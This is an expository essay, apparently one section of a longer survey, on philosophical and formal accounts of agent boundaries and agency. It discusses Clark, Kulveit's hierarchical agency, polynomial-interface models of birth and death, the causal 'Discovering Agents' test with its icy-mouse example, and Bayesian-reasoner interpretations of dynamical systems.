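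Clark extends this to tools. Hohwy had argued that if a notebook were part of someone's mind, it would be inside one boundary and outside another, so one organism would contain two overlapping agents. Clark answers with the example of a blind person's cane. While the person is using the cane, evidence about the world arrives at the cane. If they lose it, it becomes another object to look for. The person remains a single agent whose boundary has moved.

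Hohwy also doubts that tools last long enough to count as part of an agent. Someone might shoot a tiger with a gun, but over a lifetime, the biological organism alone usually keeps its predictions accurate. Clark replies that people inherit an ability to learn, which regularly brings new tools into their lives, much as a caterpillar inherits the genes that transform it. His reply makes it less plausible that tool use is an accident, but it gives no rule for how long or how closely someone must use a tool before it becomes part of them. Clark says the choice of boundary depends on what we want to explain.

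We also need a criterion for which stages belong to a process. Some wasps lay their eggs in caterpillars, and the larvae eat their hosts from inside. Matter passes continuously from the caterpillar to the wasp, but nobody would call the wasp a later stage of the caterpillar. Clark can appeal to genes here, but he has no equally clear criterion for a person who starts using a notebook or a smartphone.

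### Agents made of agents

Clark notes that boundaries also nest. Each microbe in a person's gut has its own Markov blanket, and so does the person. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems and AI alignment, wants a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, such as companies, families and states. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, he calls something an agent if a description of it in terms of beliefs and goals is short and efficient. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is much shorter than a physical description of the cat.

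Kulveit argues that game theory describes agents on the same level well, but that nothing comparable exists for the relation between a group and its members. The mathematics of voting derives a group decision from the members' preferences, but a decision is not an agent, and the mathematics cannot express how a group changes its members. Members of a cult may sincerely want whatever the cult wants, so their preferences show no conflict, yet they seem to have lost some of their agency to it. In a family that works well, both the family and its members gain.

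In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit sets three requirements for such a theory. It should use the same kind of mathematical object at every level, be rich enough to describe conflicts between levels, and represent goals, including a company's goal of making its employees more loyal. He finds Cartesian frames better suited to actions than to goals or beliefs. He considers active inference more promising because it expresses nearly everything as beliefs, but he told Filan that it does not yet provide such a theory.

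Smithe's framework meets the first requirement with a *manager* that combines two lower-level agents into one. The manager sends them observations and uses the actions they return to infer its own state and choose what the group does. The combined agent has an ordinary interface and can itself have a manager. The other two requirements are harder to meet. The manager doesn't receive its members' internal states, so it would have to infer their loyalty from their actions. Smithe proposes writing goals as logical conditions but doesn't give the details.

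Groups also replace their members, much as a cell replaces its matter. Kulveit worries that a company could gradually move its thinking from employees to AI systems and remain an agent, while its people lose their influence. The manager in Smithe's model has a fixed set of places for lower-level agents, so it can represent a replacement only if the new agent has the same interface as the old one.

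It is also unclear which groups are agents. According to *As One and Many* (2024), a group of active inference agents can form a larger one if the group maintains its own Markov blanket. But this is a weak condition, since Zarncke's solar panels also had a blanket as a group. Kulveit says he has no satisfactory answer.

A reader of his essay suggests testing whether some goal and set of beliefs would make the group's joint choice the single best one. Suppose two players can each show heads, show tails or flip a coin to decide. Each may have a good reason to flip, such as a belief that the other would exploit a predictable choice. But no shared goal makes two flips the single best joint choice, because flipping only mixes four definite outcomes, and at least one of those must be as good as the mixture. If both show heads, a shared goal of two heads would explain it, but two strangers who happened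 to show heads would also pass the test.

### Boundaries that form and fade

A polynomial interface can have infinitely many terms, so it can include a very large number of possible changes, but it must include them all from the start. *Polynomial Functors* (2023), a textbook by Niu and Spivak, gives the example of a material that breaks under too much force. A model of this material must include its broken form before it breaks. Similarly, a model of a person born in 1700 would need a term for riding a bicycle before anyone had built one. This is mostly an inconvenience in the cases of eyelids, bicycles and even butterflies, since a modeller who knows what will happen can include it.

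Birth and death are harder. Clark quotes the philosopher John Dupré, who describes a cat as a pathway from fertilised egg to kitten to adult to death. We can represent the end of this pathway by adding a term with no inputs:

$$y^4 + y + 1.$$

A machine that reaches the last term, $y^0$, has no possible input and therefore no next state, so it stops for good. This differs from closing one's eyes, because an animal with closed eyes still has one possible input, darkness, and therefore a next state.

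This makes death instantaneous. We could add intermediate terms, such as $y^3$ and $y^2$, for an animal whose sight fails in stages, but each input would still be either possible or impossible. A dying cell loses its boundary gradually. According to a passage Clark quotes from the enactive literature, once the cell stops producing its own parts, they diffuse back into the surrounding molecules. More and more gets through places that were never inputs. Critch's infiltration can measure this decline, but once the cell has dispersed, the fixed list of internal variables refers to unrelated molecules. A model of dying would have to combine a changing interface with a measure of leaks and specify when to stop treating the remains as a system.

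The beginning of a life is also hard to model, because a machine has to exist before it can change its interface. We could add a term for "not yet formed", but the machine would then already have states and a rule for leaving that condition. At that point, the molecules that will make up a cell may still be scattered among many others. The model would therefore describe a hidden cell that already exists, rather than a cell forming from things that are not cells.

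Even when something already exists, the number of systems can change. A human embryo sometimes splits into twins. If one child has the interface $y^4 + y$, two children side by side have

$$(y^4 + y) \otimes (y^4 + y) = y^{16} + 2y^4 + y,$$

where $\otimes$ combines every output of one with every output of the other and multiplies the numbers of inputs. Both pairs of eyes may be open, with 16 combinations of images, or one pair, or neither. A modeller could add these terms to the interface of the embryo. But Smithe points out that a machine with a combined interface need not consist of two separate machines. A single creature with two pairs of eyes could have exactly the same interface, so adding the terms does not tell us that there are now two children.

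## What shows that a bounded system is an agent?

Where a system ends and whether it pursues goals are separate questions. A rock has a clear surface but apparently no goals, while a company may pursue a goal even if it is unclear exactly who and what belongs to it. Conditional independence helps only with finding where a system ends. To find out whether a system pursues goals, researchers have proposed changing the consequences of its actions to see whether its behaviour changes, or checking whether its internal states work like beliefs.

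### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. In one of the paper's examples, a firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

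This definition requires more than a response to inputs. A thermostat responds to the temperature of the room, but Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent, because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Similarly, reinforcement learning would produce a different program in a different environment, but the program generally would not adapt once it had stopped learning.

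Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The system that passes the test can therefore extend far beyond the device itself, and may include a design process that ended years ago.

### A mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its new position ($X$) matches its choice only 75% of the time. Otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise, and $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not.

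The causal graph $D \rightarrow X \rightarrow U$ describes a single trial. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism* node for each variable, which represents the rule that determines the variable from its direct causes. $\widetilde D$ is the mouse's policy, $\widetilde X$ is how slippery the ice is, and $\widetilde U$ is where the cheese tends to be:

$$\begin{array}{ccccc} \widetilde D & & \widetilde X & & \widetilde U \\ \downarrow & & \downarrow & & \downarrow \\ D & \rightarrow & X & \rightarrow & U \end{array} \qquad\qquad \widetilde X \rightarrow \widetilde D, \quad \widetilde U \rightarrow \widetilde D.$$

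The two arrows on the right mean that the mouse's policy depends on the ice and on the cheese. To find them, an experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed and checks whether the policy changes. The change has to last for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

| Position matches choice | Cheese | Aiming right | Aiming left |
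|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | On the right 90% of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 75% of the time | On the right 10% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 25% of the time | On the right 90% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Any | Half the time, wherever the mouse goes | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A mouse that wants cheese will aim right in the first case and left in the second and third. In the last case, it has no reason to prefer either side.

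An arrow between mechanisms is not enough to show a purpose. A damp climate changes how a hinge responds to a push, because the hinge rusts, but the hinge has no goal. Kenton and colleagues therefore look for *terminal* arrows. An arrow from $\widetilde W$ to $\widetilde V$ is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. $\widetilde V$ still responds to $\widetilde W$ when $W$ no longer affects any other variable.
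2. $\widetilde V$ stops responding to $\widetilde W$ when $V$ no longer affects any other variable.

The hinge fails the second test, because it would rust even if it were not attached to a door. The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's policy passes both, because getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph and the mouse would have no reason to adapt if its choice did not affect where it went. The arrow from the ice fails the first test. As Kenton, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), the mouse stops adapting to the ice if its own position makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse therefore values its position only as a means to the cheese.

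A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a goal if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Kenton and colleagues prove that classifying variables this way identifies the agents correctly under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy and never switch between equally good ones without a reason. The procedure can give wrong answers when the assumptions fail. It treats a human and a robot assistant as one agent if they share a goal, and it can miss an agent whose choices affect its own payoff only by changing how someone else behaves.

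### Who chooses the variables?

The mouse example resembles Eisenstat's agent that steps left or right, since no fixed list of cells contained that agent in every case. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a variable for the mouse's position. They advise against variables whose values can rule each other out, which excludes separate variables for "mouse in the left square" and "mouse in the right square". A single position variable follows this advice, but to define it, the modeller must already be able to recognise the mouse. The procedure finds connections between given variables, so it presupposes the kind of division that definitions of boundaries try to supply.

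The choice of variables also affects what counts as a decision. Kenton and colleagues describe a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. In a model that includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. In a model that omits only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. In a model that omits only the readings, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the goal. All three descriptions are reasonable, because a designer is responsible for the thermometer in each. But the label "decision" marks where purposeful adaptation enters the chosen variables, and that may be far from the thing that adapts.

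The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. An *actor–critic* program learns from rewards using two components. The critic tries to predict the reward for each action accurately, and the actor chooses the action that the critic rates most highly. A detailed model contains two agents, neither of which directly pursues the reward, while a coarser model that leaves out the critic contains one agent that does pursue it. Kenton and colleagues suggested that both models were accurate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, proved that the coarser model is a valid causal abstraction of the detailed one, meaning that corresponding interventions have matching results in both.

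### States that work like beliefs

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when we can say that a physical system has beliefs. They start with a *machine*, which has a set of internal states and a rule that gives the probabilities of its next state for each input. An *interpretation* assigns each state $y$ a belief, which consists of a probability $\psi(h \mid y)$ for each hypothesis $h$ about the outside world. It also includes a model $\phi(s \mid h)$, which gives the probability of each input $s$ if $h$ is true.

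In the simplest case, where the true hypothesis never changes, the interpretation is consistent if the following holds whenever input $s$ can take the machine from state $y$ to state $y'$:

$$\psi(h \mid y)\,\phi(s \mid h) = \psi_S(s \mid y)\,\psi(h \mid y').$$

Here $\psi_S(s \mid y)$ is the probability that the machine, under this interpretation, assigns to the input $s$ before receiving it. The equation is Bayes' rule, with $\psi(h \mid y)$ as the old belief and $\psi(h \mid y')$ as the new one. A machine with a consistent interpretation is a *reasoner*.

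One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails. We can interpret it as deciding between two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 75% of the time or 25% of the time. If the counter shows $k$, its belief in the first hypothesis is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3^{-k}},$$

which is 50% at 0, 75% at 1 and 90% at 2. These are the beliefs that Bayes' rule requires. For example, if the counter is at 1 and the coin lands heads, the odds change from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1.

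The same counter has other consistent interpretations, and nothing inside it favours one over another. If the two hypotheses are instead that the coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, we only replace the 3 in the formula with 1.5, and a count of 2 means a belief of 69%.

Virgo and colleagues also describe a machine that keeps separate counts of heads and tails. We can interpret it as considering every possible bias of the coin, or only a 75% or 25% chance of heads. After 30 heads and 28 tails, the first interpretation gives the next toss about a 52% chance of landing heads, and the second gives it 70%. Both interpretations fit because consistency depends only on how the machine's states change, not on what is really outside it. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether wider facts, such as a designer's intention or natural selection, could favour one interpretation.

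A reasoner's beliefs can therefore be consistent but false. In the free energy principle, by contrast, the beliefs come from the true statistics of the environment. Virgo and colleagues consider it an advantage to separate beliefs from these statistics, partly because their approach then does not need a stationary distribution.

Every machine has a trivial interpretation with a single hypothesis, but a finite machine has only trivial interpretations if every input gives it a nonzero chance of moving from any state to any other. This makes the definition very strict for real systems, which are rarely free of noise. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning.

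A reasoner is also not yet an agent, because it has no goals and takes no actions. McGregor and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, went on to attribute goals as well as beliefs. Like the causal definition, the 2021 definition assumes a boundary from the start, in this case the one between the machine and its inputs.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel and colleagues argue that choices like these are unavoidable, so a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame. A frame consists of a boundary, a set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions, a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and a standard for what counts as adaptation. They regard each choice as arbitrary.

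Their argument is strongest for goals. We can describe a rock as trying to roll downhill, or a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C as trying to set the temperature to 20°C. Any behaviour is compatible with a goal under which all outcomes are equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this but point out that we can't predict anything from such a goal. They call a variable a *non-trivial agent* only if its behaviour also changes when other mechanisms change. The rusting hinge would still qualify if we allowed such goals, so a useful definition must also require a goal that rules out some behaviour.

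The argument is less convincing for adaptation. Abel and colleagues point out that a fixed policy is adaptive if we count changes in output but not if we count changes in policy. These are different properties, and a definition can specify which one it requires. An ordinary thermostat changes its output but not its policy, regardless of who describes it.

A definition of boundaries can be useful even if it depends on a frame. The speed of a car also depends on a frame of reference, but two physicists who name the same frame will agree about the speed. Similarly, whether a division forms a Markov blanket is a factual question once the modeller has stated the frame. A Cartesian frame specifies the agent's options and possible environments from the start. Abel and colleagues themselves mention Markov blankets as one way to specify the boundary in a frame. Their argument therefore counts against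 a definition only if it is meant to find each agent's one true boundary. Other definitions just need to include their frame.

Physicists also have rules for converting measurements between frames. Abel and colleagues have no such rules and leave a mathematical definition of frames to future work. Causal abstraction partly fills this gap by connecting the two descriptions of the actor–critic program. It also limits what a change of description can do. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if a variable's underlying mechanisms never respond to anything, a coarser model cannot make it a non-trivial agent. The theorem requires that the coarser model preserve every distinction among the variable's direct causes and that each intervention in the coarser model correspond to one in the detailed model.

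Some frames also work better than others. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences, predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own goals, and compared these predictions with a baseline that ignored the changes. Relative to the baseline, treating countries as agents reduced the error by 88.6% when countries chose the median vote, and by 95.0% under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others. But it increased the error by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

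The last result could partly reflect a neural network's failure to learn how citizens' preferences translate into a country's goals. Still, it makes sense that a country ruled by a different random person each time has no stable goal. Abel and colleagues could reply that preferring accurate predictions is itself part of a frame, but the same is true of every scientific classification.

### What an intervention adds

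Suppose a clockwork mouse always aims right. On the ice in the first row of the table, it ends up on the right 75% of the time and gets the cheese 70% of the time, like the living mouse. Recordings of the two mice's choices, positions and success would have the same statistics, however long they were, so no measure calculated from those statistics, including conditional mutual information, could distinguish the two mice. But if an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, the living mouse will learn to aim left and still get the cheese 70% of the time, while the clockwork mouse will get it only 30% of the time.

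If the cheese happened to move, an observer might see the same difference without intervening, but the changes in the policy and the cheese could have a common cause. For example, the person who puts out the cheese might also steer the clockwork mouse. An experimenter can rule this out by tossing a coin to decide where the cheese will usually be and keeping the result from that person. This is another reason to start from causal mechanisms instead of a distribution over histories, as a critic of Critch's definition proposed.

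The absence of a response is weaker evidence, because a living mouse may not have noticed the change or may need more time to learn. Interventions also cannot determine which beliefs a system has if several interpretations fit its dynamics. For example, both pairs of hypotheses about the coin will remain consistent with how the counter changes, whatever sequence of heads and tails an experimenter feeds into it.

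A response also does not determine the agent's boundary. If the clockwork mouse's maker notices that the mouse keeps missing the cheese and adjusts it to aim left, the mouse and its maker together pass the test that the mouse failed by itself.
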